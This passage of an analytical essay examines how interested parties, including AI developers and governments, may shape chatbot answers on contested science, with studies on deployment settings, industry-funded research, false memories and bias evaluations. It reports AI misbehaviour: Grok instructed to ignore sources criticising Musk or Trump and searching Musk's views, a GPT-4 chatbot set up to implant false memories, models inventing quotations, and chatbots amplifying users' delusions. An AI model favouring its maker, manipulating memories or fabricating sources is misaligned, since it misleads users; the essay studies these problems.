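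The government could become another interested party, because the officials who decide whether a model is neutral work for an administration with positions on many scientific questions. The order singles out only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and its description includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study with data. On the day Trump signed the order, the administration published an AI plan that recommended removing references to misinformation and climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risks.

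The order doesn't prescribe an answer to any scientific question, and it tells officials to give companies latitude in how they comply. Companies may still try to guess what their customer wants to hear. That same month, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A government could also shape the market without demanding any change to a model, much as in industrial selection, by buying models whose answers it already likes.

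### One model with two different answers

A developer can change a model's answers without retraining it, for example by editing its standing instructions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) looked for the effects of such settings by asking models to rate a pseudo-scientific claim. The claim came from Frank Salter, who argues that people have a genetic interest in their own ethnic group and that migration erodes that interest. Salter starts from the accepted idea that evolution can favour helping relatives, but then treats ethnic groups as if they were families, which biologists reject.

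The researchers asked more than 25 versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the claim's scientific credibility from 0 to 100. They repeated the test four times between October 2025 and February 2026. Where possible, they used both the public website and the API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software. They also asked about a basic fact of evolution and a discredited theory of inheritance, both of which every model rated correctly.

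In tests through the API in November 2025, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast gave Salter's claim average scores of 70 and 75. Scarso and colleagues describe this as two to five times higher than all other models. Most of the others gave it between 15 and 36, but one version of Gemini gave it 45, and the "reasoning" versions of the two Grok models gave it 50 to 54. Another Gemini model had given it 63 in the October test. So Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast gave unusually high scores, but the gap was smaller than that comparison suggests.

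The scores also depended on how the researchers reached the model. These are averages from February 2026:

| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

Grok's average score of 5.5 on the website comes from thirteen scores of 0, one of 40 and one of 42. Scarso's team thinks the zeros were a malfunction rather than a judgement, because Grok's output included no reasons for them. Grok's website scores had also changed abruptly before, ranging from 10 to 92 in October and settling at about 71 two weeks later. In between, Elon Musk, xAI's owner, shared a post that mentioned an update to Grok's instructions, but xAI published no explanation.

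Scarso and colleagues conclude that a commercial model's stance on such a claim results from its deployment settings and is not a stable property of the model. The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Through the API, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 in November and 75.0 in February, which looks very much like a stable property. Grok 3 and Grok 4 scored 30 and 24, also through the API, so the difference between them and the Fast versions may well come from training. The website's jump to 71 could also mean that xAI had switched visitors to a different model, since Grok 4 Fast scored almost exactly that through the API. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, which strengthens the researchers' demand that companies disclose such changes.

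Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on the website, but rated it 25 every time through the API. Scarso's team calls refusal the most defensible response, because a number puts the claim on the same scale as real science. A better answer would separate the accepted biology from the conclusion that doesn't follow from it, but the test asked for a single number.

Most studies reach models only through the API and may therefore miss what ordinary users see. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise its objectivity. That promise is worth having, but users can't check whether OpenAI keeps it, and it doesn't cover instructions that compromise objectivity by accident.

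### Questions about the developers' own products

Developers have an obvious stake in how their chatbots answer some questions. If chatbots harm teenagers, developers may face lawsuits and age limits. If training on copyrighted books is illegal, they may owe the writers a lot of money. High estimates of AI's energy use make it harder to get permission for new data centres.

Developers' interests are less straightforward when the controversy is about the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity. A developer that plays down the risk may avoid regulation, while one that stresses it may make its products seem powerful, or win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Either position could be sincere. Bero and Grundy's test for a conflict of interest, that it causes bias in a predictable direction, doesn't work well here.

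Developers' rules partly address the companies' own interests. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company. In one of its examples, a user with little money asks about upgrading to a paid plan, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. In another, the model writes a critique of OpenAI on request. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people.

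But OpenAI also lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals of the Model Spec, and Anthropic asks Claude to take such harm to the company into account. A company can reasonably want its chatbot not to libel people. A question like "Does ChatGPT harm teenagers?" is harder, because an accurate answer might damage OpenAI's reputation. The ban on pursuing revenue should still require an accurate answer, though OpenAI's examples deal with simpler cases.

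Even a model that follows these rules perfectly has to learn about AI partly from what AI companies publish. In August 2025, for instance, Google reported that a typical text question to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. Google has the best data on this, and the figure may well be right. But it excludes the energy used to train the model and doesn't cover requests for images or video.

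### Industry ties in technology research

Research on social media gives some idea of how extensive such influence can be, and several of the companies involved also develop AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. The researchers used public records to find authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or published with their employees. They counted only ties within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

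They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Software like InfluenceMapper, which relies on what papers disclose, would therefore miss more than half of the articles with ties.

Articles with industry ties also received about twice as much attention as the others, including more citations, news coverage and mentions on Wikipedia. Their findings would therefore probably appear more often in training data taken from the web. The researchers don't know why these articles get more attention. One innocent possibility is that access to company data makes the studies more interesting.

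About a third of the academic editors also had ties to industry, as did 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named. The researchers estimate from these figures that 80% of the articles had a tie to industry through an author, editor or reviewer, and conclude that at most one in five was independent of industry influence. That wording is too strong, because a tie is only an opportunity for influence, and here it could be a single paper written with a Microsoft employee. But the public records captured only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors, so the researchers probably missed many ties.

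Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common than expected in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users rather than product design, although the study can't show that funding caused it. Research on mental health, which matters most for young users, had about the expected share of ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues had already described how technology companies might shape research, in an essay that argues from examples. One example is that Meta's researchers, when looking for benefits to well-being, accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. Studies of Facebook's possible political harms, which Meta conducted with academics, used stricter rules. In one, leaving the platform was followed by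 a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After correction for testing many outcomes, the value rose to 0.076, and the study reported no significant effect, although that value would have met the standard used for well-being.

Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the problem is the lenient standard for benefits. A few examples that critics selected can't show that Meta does this routinely. The same four researchers wrote the essay and the study of the 295 articles, so the two are not independent evidence of a problem.

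Their essay also describes companies suppressing research. Leaked documents suggested that Meta had held back findings about risks to children, and Meta replied that it would have deleted such data only to protect minors' privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper, while Google said that she had resigned. AI companies have a similar advantage over outside researchers, because only they have the full records of how people use their chatbots.

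### Whether models favour their makers

Some evidence suggests that models favour the companies that made them, but little of it concerns science. In 2025 Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and a colleague gave four widely used models word-association tasks. The models mostly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, and less flattering words with competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, where the models often didn't seem able to identify themselves. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, it favoured the competitor. This fits Scarso's argument about deployment settings, since a chatbot's standing instructions usually identify its maker.

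Grok has shown the clearest signs of favouritism in ordinary use. In February 2025, users found an instruction for it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without asking, and the company removed it. That July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had been trying to align itself with the company, and instructed it to rely on its own analysis instead.

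These incidents don't show how often models favour their makers, and word associations are very different from answers about copyright or teenagers' mental health. The companies' own bias tests mostly concern politics. No published study seems to have compared the leading models' answers about harm to young users, energy use, copyright and AI risk to see whether each model describes its own developer more favourably than the other models do. Even that comparison would miss a bias in favour of the whole industry if all the models shared it.

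## How should an answer on such a controversy be written?

The developers' published rules ask for accurate and fair answers, but they don't explain what a model should do when interested parties helped to write the evidence. A model could follow these steps:

1. Divide the question into separate claims. A word like "repressed" can cover both a well-supported claim and a weak one, so a single yes or no would be wrong about one of them.
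2. State the evidence for each claim by kind of study. Hospital records, experiments and people's own accounts go wrong in different ways, so readers need to know which kind supports a claim.
3. Count reports that share a source once. Otherwise the side that publishes most will seem to have the best evidence.
4. Apply the same discount for interest to every side. The amount can differ, since a sponsor that ran a trial had more influence than one that only paid for it, but the rule has to be the same.
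5. Report what qualified researchers hold and where they split. Users can't survey a field themselves, and the model's own reading of the evidence may be wrong.
6. Mention who shaped the debate only where this changes the weight of a claim or explains a word the reader will meet. Stories about motives are easier to remember than evidence and can crowd it out.
7. Say what finding would change the answer. This shows the reader how firm the answer is.

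### Working through the question about repression

The question "Can people repress memories of abuse and recover them later?" contains two of the five claims about recovered memory, that people can go years without recalling real abuse and that repression causes this. A good answer also has to cover false memories, because someone who learns only that recovery is possible may assume every recovered memory is true.

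Some users may mean deliberate suppression, a possibility that Otgaar, Wang and Howe discuss. These users would take a flat "no" as a denial that anyone avoids thinking about abuse.

The kinds of evidence differ from claim to claim. Hospital records and corroborated cases support forgetting and recovery, and experiments support false memories. The evidence for repression consists largely of case reports of dissociative amnesia. But according to *False memories in forensic psychology*, the 128 cases published between 2000 and 2020 do not meet the DSM-5 criteria, which require doctors to rule out explanations such as faking and brain damage.

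An answer should count shared sources only once on the sceptical side too. Five of the 17 articles in *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* are a study and four commentaries that one journal published in 1997. Together they contain one set of data and several opinions about it.

A reader should also be a little more cautious about both sides because each has an interest in the dispute. Several people who wrote that review have argued against repression for years. Markowitsch and Staniloiu, who describe patients with dissociative amnesia, have long defended the diagnosis. These interests give little reason to discount the hospital records, which doctors made before the dispute began.

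Researchers and therapists disagree about repression. Patihis, Ho and colleagues (2014) called this a "scientist-practitioner gap" in *Are the "Memory Wars" Over?*. An answer that says only "experts disagree" hides this gap. Researchers agree with one another more than their arguments suggest, as Otgaar and colleagues acknowledged when they welcomed Brewin's scepticism about unconscious repression.

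The answer can leave out the survivors' movement and the False Memory Syndrome Foundation, because the best evidence doesn't depend on either. If the user had asked about "false memory syndrome", the answer would need to explain that the term is not a recognised diagnosis and that a group founded by accused parents made it popular.

### Three answers

This answer creates false balance:

> Experts disagree about whether people can repress memories of abuse. Many therapists say the mind buries painful memories, which people can recover years later. Other psychologists say recovered memories are false and come from suggestion. Both sides have evidence, so it's up to you which you find more convincing.

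"Experts disagree" is true, but the user can't tell what they disagree about. The sentence on therapists combines forgetting with repression, so the good evidence for forgetting seems to support both. The sentence on "other psychologists" attributes to them a view that few hold, since even leading sceptics accept that recovered memories can be real. The last sentence treats the two positions as equally supported and leaves the user to choose by instinct.

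The next answer creates false certainty:

> No, repressed memory is a discredited myth. Research shows that people remember traumatic events well. Recovered memories are false memories that therapists have implanted. The idea survives because therapists make money from it.

"No" answers both halves of the question, although there is fairly strong evidence that some people recover memories of real abuse. Most people do remember trauma well, but the user asked about the exceptions. The sentence about implanted memories presents something that has happened as something that always happens. The remark about money offers a motive instead of evidence, and applies it to only one side. It would be just as wrong to say that repression must be real because psychiatric manuals list dissociative amnesia.

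This answer follows the procedure:

> Some people go years without recalling real abuse and then remember it, but there is little good evidence that the cause is repression, in which the mind unconsciously blocks out trauma. In one study, 38% of women whose childhood abuse was in hospital records did not mention it to interviewers about 17 years later. In another, researchers corroborated the accounts of 37% of the people who had recalled abuse outside therapy. Ordinary forgetting, avoiding the subject, or only later recognising an event as abuse could explain such cases. Experiments show that suggestion can also create memories of events that never happened, and some therapists have created false memories of abuse this way. So a memory's return after years doesn't show whether it is true. Most memory researchers doubt that repression happens, though many therapists believe it does. The case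 for it would be stronger if studies showed that people forget documented abuse more often than equally old and unusual events that were not traumatic.

The opening sentence answers the question and separates recovery from repression. The two sentences about studies describe the kind of evidence available, and "did not mention" avoids claiming that all of the women had forgotten. The sentence on ordinary forgetting explains how a memory can be recovered without having been repressed. The sentence on suggestion mentions therapy because suggestion has happened there, but gives no rate because nobody knows one. "So the fact that a memory came back" keeps the user from drawing a conclusion about a particular person. The sentence on researchers and therapists identifies who disagrees, and the last one describes evidence that would change the answer.

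The answer omits the awkward result that none of the 16 people who had recalled abuse in therapy had corroboration. A longer answer should include this result and caution that the group was small.

### Smoking and sugar

The same steps produce a much shorter answer to "Does smoking cause lung cancer?":

> Yes. Studies of large populations, animal experiments and the chemistry of smoke all show that it does, and researchers agree.

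Whether smoking causes lung cancer is a single claim, and the independent evidence for it is so strong that no reasonable allowance for the interests of the parties involved would change the conclusion. The answer doesn't need to mention the tobacco companies, but a user who asks why people once doubted the link should hear about them.

For "Does sugar cause heart disease?", the answer needs a qualification:

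> Eating a lot of sugar probably raises the risk, mainly because sugary drinks contribute to weight gain and diabetes. Researchers still dispute whether sugar does particular harm beyond its calories, and studies with food-industry ties tend to favour one side. Long trials comparing sugar with other carbohydrates at equal calories would help settle this. Saturated fat also raises the risk.

The industry ties belong in the answer because they affect how much weight to give studies in an unresolved dispute. The 1967 Harvard review doesn't belong in it because better evidence has replaced that review. The answer includes the sentence about fat because many people have heard that the sugar industry invented the case against fat.

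### When the memory is the user's own

Someone may instead write, "I keep getting images of something my uncle did when I was six. Did it really happen?" The chatbot should neither confirm nor deny the event, because it has only the user's account. No study can settle the question, and the share of other people's memories that researchers corroborated is almost no help in judging this one.

The case of Lynn Price Gondolf, from *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, shows why confirming is dangerous. Gondolf went to a therapist about an eating disorder and said her uncle had repeatedly raped her as a child. The therapist thought her symptoms were too severe for that to explain them fully and suggested that her parents had abused her as well. She came to believe it, but years later decided it was not true. So a person can have both a real memory of abuse and a false one that developed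 around it.

Denying that the abuse happened can do as much damage. It may have happened, and according to the same review, people can stop believing in a memory after someone tells them it is wrong.

Questions can also influence what people remember. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second robbery video and wrote witness statements with GPT-4. About half used the ordinary model, and the rest used one instructed to ask open questions such as "What color was the vehicle?" instead of "Was the vehicle red?" Both groups later got about 24 of 50 factual questions right. But people who felt clearer about the event tended to remember more only in the group with open questions. The sample is tiny, so this is only a hint that open questions help people judge their own memories.

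One participant assumed the account was right because the assistant "didn't say I was wrong". An assistant that only asks neutral questions may therefore seem to agree, so it should say plainly that it can't judge whether the event happened.

The best-known evidence of what a bad chatbot could do is *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. One group took a memory test straight away. The other three first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, from a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a "police chatbot" that used GPT-4. One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

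The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to praise answers that accepted the false details and to elaborate on them. When one participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

| Group | False details accepted immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
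| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot using GPT-4 | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, so people in the GPT-4 group accepted 1.8 of them on average. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the 36.4% as a share of users, which is a more alarming claim. The gap between the GPT-4 and survey groups also shrank from about 15 points to 8 within a week, mostly because the survey group came to accept more false details.

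The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when someone sets it up to mislead, but not how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. Some participants may also have trusted the "police" without remembering the detail themselves. Elizabeth Loftus co-wrote the study, so it deserves slightly less weight, as work by an interested party usually does. But the basic effect of misleading questions is well established. *The misinformation effect*, by Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, describes it as robust, though Loftus worked on that paper too.

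In a later experiment, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read a news article, and some then discussed it with GPT-4o or read its summary. False information produced more false memories when it was slipped into the chat than when it was slipped into the summary. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, points out that the summary's own effect was too small to rule out chance. Four of the five *Slip Through the Chat* authors had worked on the first experiment, so the study provides new data but not an independent replication.

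In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report. Errors in the report impaired their memory. Asking people to look for errors, or showing them body-camera footage, largely prevented this. Most childhoods aren't filmed, so a chatbot usually can't use footage to correct a false memory of abuse.

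Users can also sway the chatbot's answers. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four models on 50 statements, including the claim that hypnosis can help retrieve suppressed or forgotten memories. In general, the models accepted more of the statements when the user began with "I truly believe". When given a passage arguing for each statement, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of them, up from 22%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. Pasting in a chapter from a self-help book about forgotten abuse could have a similar effect on some models.

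A reasonable reply to the person with the images of an uncle might be:

> I can't tell whether this happened, and I don't want to push you towards either answer. Some memories that return after years are of real events and some are not, and you can't tell which from how vivid they feel. You don't have to search for more details to deserve help with how you feel now. If you want a record, you could write down what you remember in your own words and note what you are unsure of. A therapist who doesn't assume an answer could help you. If you or a child might be in danger now, I urge you to contact the emergency services or a child protection service.

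The reply asks no questions about the event. It also does not suggest hypnosis, guided imagery or dream analysis, which *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* lists among the techniques therapists once used to search for hidden memories. If the user wants to talk, the chatbot can ask "What would you like to tell me?" but should not suggest details or keep asking for more.

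### Suspicion and authority

Explaining who paid for research can encourage people to see a plot behind every finding. *INDRA*'s case study of paraquat, a weedkiller that some studies link to Parkinson's disease, includes both a strong and a weak use of such information. The strong one connects the manufacturer, Syngenta, to a particular paper. In a confidential 2009 presentation, Syngenta said that it had consulted scientists under the guidance of Colin Berry and another professor, and that a publication would follow in 2010. Berry's paper doubting the link appeared that year, and according to *INDRA*, he did not disclose the work.

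*INDRA* also points out that Douglas Weed, who rejected the link in a 2021 article and declared no conflicts, had served on an expert panel for Monsanto. The connection is worth knowing, but it is weak evidence about his paraquat article, because the panel was about Monsanto's glyphosate and paraquat is another company's product.

A model should therefore name an interested party only when a document connects it to the claim in question, and should give the other evidence alongside. This matters more in long conversations, where a user who already suspects a cover-up could easily take each new sponsor the model names as proof of it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed transcripts from 19 people who had suffered severe delusional episodes while using chatbots, and found that users and chatbots amplified each other's false beliefs. These people had volunteered their transcripts to a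 study of chatbot harms, so the findings don't show how common the problem is.

Another worry is that a model that departs from the textbook view assumes an authority that nobody gave it and nobody can question. The procedure limits this by requiring the model to report what qualified researchers think, even if its own reading of the evidence differs. In 1980, a model following the procedure would have given the same wrong answer about ulcers as the textbooks, perhaps with a note about the few researchers who disagreed. That is a real drawback, but a model that overruled specialists whenever it found their evidence weak would probably make more mistakes than it corrected.

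The model still has to decide who counts as qualified, and textbooks don't always provide a clear standard. Koopman and Zuccon took their 50 myths from a well-known book and marked every one false, including "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people", which is at least partly true. Developers could make these judgements easier to challenge by publishing worked examples on disputed subjects and correcting them when critics find mistakes.

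### Invented sources and INDRA's tags

A model that tries to trace where research came from may invent its origins. Daniel Akselrad, who developed INDRA, and the historian Robert Proctor report a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions about industry archives without access to any documents. Of its responses, 65% contained quotations that nobody could verify, and none gave a document number that led to an actual document. A false claim that a company funded a study is worse than no claim, because it could discredit good research and harm the people who did it.

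INDRA, which is built on Claude, reduces this risk by answering from documents that the researcher selects. It tags sentences that rely on the model's training as "domain knowledge" and those that go beyond the literal text as "interpretation". A separate program without a language model checks each quotation against the scanned original. INDRA also has to report when the documents contain no evidence for a claim.

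In other tests, INDRA invented none of 3,643 quotations, while Sonnet 5 invented a handful when given the same documents. Sonnet 5 also credited 5.1% of real quotations to the wrong document, or 9.2% when it had more to read, compared with about 0.5% for INDRA. Akselrad's interest as the tool's developer is more relevant here than Proctor's work testifying against cigarette makers, which gives Proctor no obvious reason to exaggerate these particular figures.

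A correctly tagged source can still be misleading. In one test, INDRA used Exxon's employee magazines to answer that the company regarded climate as a "taken-seriously physical phenomenon", although Exxon was campaigning against climate science. Akselrad and Proctor call this the gullibility problem. The choice of documents also affects the answer. Their sample answer on the weedkiller glyphosate is suitably qualified and includes a large study that found no link to cancer, but it doesn't mention that most regulators consider glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer.

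An ordinary chatbot could adopt the simplest of these rules. It should say which statements come from a document it has just read, and if it has no document showing who funded a study, it should say that it doesn't know.

### Whether anyone reads the details

More information about sources helps only if people use it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims have support and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. In a test, 26 NASA scientists and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, using the tool for one and ordinary source links for the other.

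Participants found PaperTrail harder to use, and their trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale when they used it. But they kept about as much of the draft, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means nothing changed. The score measures how many words people changed, not whether they fixed the mistakes, so correcting one crucial number would barely affect it. Even so, the participants were experienced researchers with about 20 minutes for each task, and most chatbot users will make less effort.

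People are likely to leave long answers unread, so the first sentence has to be accurate by itself. Details about studies and sponsors can go lower down or behind a link. For example, if an answer about repressed memory opens with "Some people do go years without recalling real abuse and then remember it," the same sentence also has to include the doubt about repression. Otherwise, someone who reads no further would miss half the answer.

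## How can such answers be tested?

A developer who wants a model to answer like the third example on repression needs a way to measure how close it comes. The simplest option is a neutrality score, which measures how evenly a model treats two sides. But a chatbot that told everyone "experts disagree, and both sides have a point" would get a perfect score even when asked whether smoking causes lung cancer.

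A neutrality score also has to be measured from a midpoint. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts about 107 Swedish political issues, and researchers compared the texts with the parties' positions. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. That middle is a sensible reference point for a question like whether to cut taxes, but not for a factual question, because it moves whenever a party changes its programme, even if the evidence hasn't changed.

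### A signed measure of error

A better score would compare the support an answer conveys with the support experts give the claim. The following version is only an illustration. Let *p* be the support that an expert panel gives a claim and *a* the support that the answer conveys, both from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If both are on the same side of 0.5, then

error = |*a* − 0.5| − |*p* − 0.5|

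The error is the answer's distance from an even split (0.5) minus the panel's, so it is positive when the answer conveys more certainty than the panel and negative when it conveys less. If the panel puts a claim at 0.9 and the answer conveys 0.5, the error is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which is false balance. If the panel puts it at 0.55 and the answer conveys 0.95, the error is 0.45 − 0.05 = +0.4, which is false certainty.

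A tester has to flag answers on the wrong side separately. Otherwise an answer that conveys 0.1 when the panel says 0.9 would get an error of 0, even though it states the opposite of what the panel thinks. Averaging the errors would also hide problems, because errors of −0.4 on vaccines and +0.4 on the origin of Covid-19 would average 0.

Measuring *a* is difficult because chatbots mostly answer in prose rather than probabilities. A tester could ask for a numerical rating, as Scarso and colleagues did, but a model could give a sensible rating and still write a misleading paragraph.

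Another method is to count cautious phrases. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated auditor that looks for subjects on which a model states contested claims without hedging. It tests whether this happens more than 33% of the time. One of its example questions is whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation. Controlled trials have mostly found that they don't, so a plain "no" may be better than a hedged answer. A model could also pass by adding "some researchers believe" to every claim.

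A better test would be to show an answer to people who don't know the subject and ask them what share of experts accept the claim. A second model could do this more cheaply. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a judge model read descriptions of two worlds, one where a false claim held and one where it didn't, without being told which was real. It then judged which world an answer fitted. A separate judge graded only an answer's final conclusion and ignored any labels the answering model had put on its own statements. This would catch an answer that calls a question open and then argues for one side. Both judges chose between true, false and ambiguous, so they would need a finer scale to give a value for *a*.

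### Changing one thing at a time

The signed error doesn't explain why an answer is wrong. To find out, a tester can give a model a question and some documents, change one detail and ask again. The published experiments on source weighting did this with track records and repeated tables. The same approach works for the details that matter most when interested parties have shaped the evidence:

| Change | What a sound answer should do |
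|---|---|
| Name the product's maker, instead of a public agency, as the funder of a study that found no harm | Give the study less weight, but not treat it as evidence of harm |
| Add a reworded copy of one document | Stay the same |
| Reveal that a journal has retracted one paper | Stop relying on that paper and leave the other evidence as it was |
| Move an equally strong interest from one side to the other | Apply the same discount to the other side |
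| Reverse the order of the documents | Stay the same |

A model needs to pass all five tests, because one that never changes its answer would pass the copying and order tests, and one that reacts to every detail might pass the other three.

The fourth test must pair each finding with an interest that favours it. Suppose two scientists disagree about whether a food dye is safe. In one version, the scientist who calls it safe owns shares in its maker. In the other, the scientist who reports harm owns shares in a competitor. The AI system should discount both claims equally, because each scientist gains from their own finding. If the tester instead gave the maker's shares to the scientist who reports harm, that scientist would be arguing against their own interest, and the report would deserve full weight.

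A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a tester should ask each version many times and compare the difference between versions with this ordinary variation. Invented products make the clearest tests, because a model has already been trained on a great deal of material about a subject like glyphosate, and one new document should often make little difference to its answer.

Testers can also misjudge what the right response would be. In *Change One Label, Flip the Verdict*, the Election Truth Alliance (2026) reports giving 45 models identical charts of election data, with and without labels identifying the 2024 election in Georgia. Most models' conclusions changed when the labels were included. The group, which argues that Georgia's results contain unexplained anomalies, presents this as a sign of bias. But the label is relevant evidence, because it lets a model use what it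 has learned about that election, and the model may be right to change its answer.

### The companies' tests of political bias

Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests of a related problem, political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches one topic from opposing political perspectives, for example by asking about Democratic and then Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether they helped both sides equally, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

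On the first measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 scored lowest on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini, which scored highest. The comparison was uneven because the Claude models, Grok and Llama had their usual standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

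Later Claude models have scored higher. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website. The site could not find how many pairs that run used or which model graded it.

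This test doesn't measure accuracy, which Anthropic also wants from Claude on these subjects. The grader judges even-handedness by looking for similar depth, engagement and "strength of evidence provided" on both sides. That is fair when someone wants help arguing for or against a tax. But if the paired prompts were requests for evidence that vaccines do and don't cause autism, a model could score well by making the two cases look equally strong.

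When used as graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But graders that agree can still share a weakness, and a neutral tone can mislead them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

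OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions that cover 100 topics from five political angles. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. At worst, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged questions caused the most bias, especially those from a liberal angle.

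OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar and the bias occurs only in those responses, fewer than about 0.17% of them would show signs of it. This is still low, though the estimate depends on the grader noticing the bias.

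OpenAI counts selective coverage of one side as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". The grader therefore has to decide whether a dispute is real before marking the answer, and a company that manufactures a dispute is trying to influence that decision.

Neither company's test covers where evidence comes from. Anthropic's test doesn't vary who paid for a study or whether two reports share a source. OpenAI's leaves out web search because search depends on separate systems for choosing sources. A model could therefore score very well on both tests and still rely on a ghostwritten review.

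### ConflictScore

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem by comparing an answer with the documents behind it. A model divides the answer into small claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The other is the average share of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict a claim. Lower scores are better. A document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim, so a sentence that mentions both a rule and its exceptions scores better than one that states only the rule.

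The labelling works well. In 93% of 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether the documents conflicted. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its apparent errors and found that the reference label was wrong in 28.

They then asked three models to write short reports from contradictory documents on 100 subjects. About half of the claims in the reports faced conflicting evidence, and telling the models to be cautious barely helped. The share of such claims fell from 51.3% to 50.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and to 50.2% with more detailed instructions. For Qwen3, it fell from 53.9% to 52.0% but rose to 55.8% with the detailed instructions. The detailed instructions may have encouraged sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y", which are fair summaries but become two one-sided claims when the method splits them.

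Feedback about conflicts improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Four models gained between 1 and 4 percentage points over ordinary retrieval when they could revise their answers. But one revision replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The model first answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer to say that chewing it is illegal, because several documents said so.

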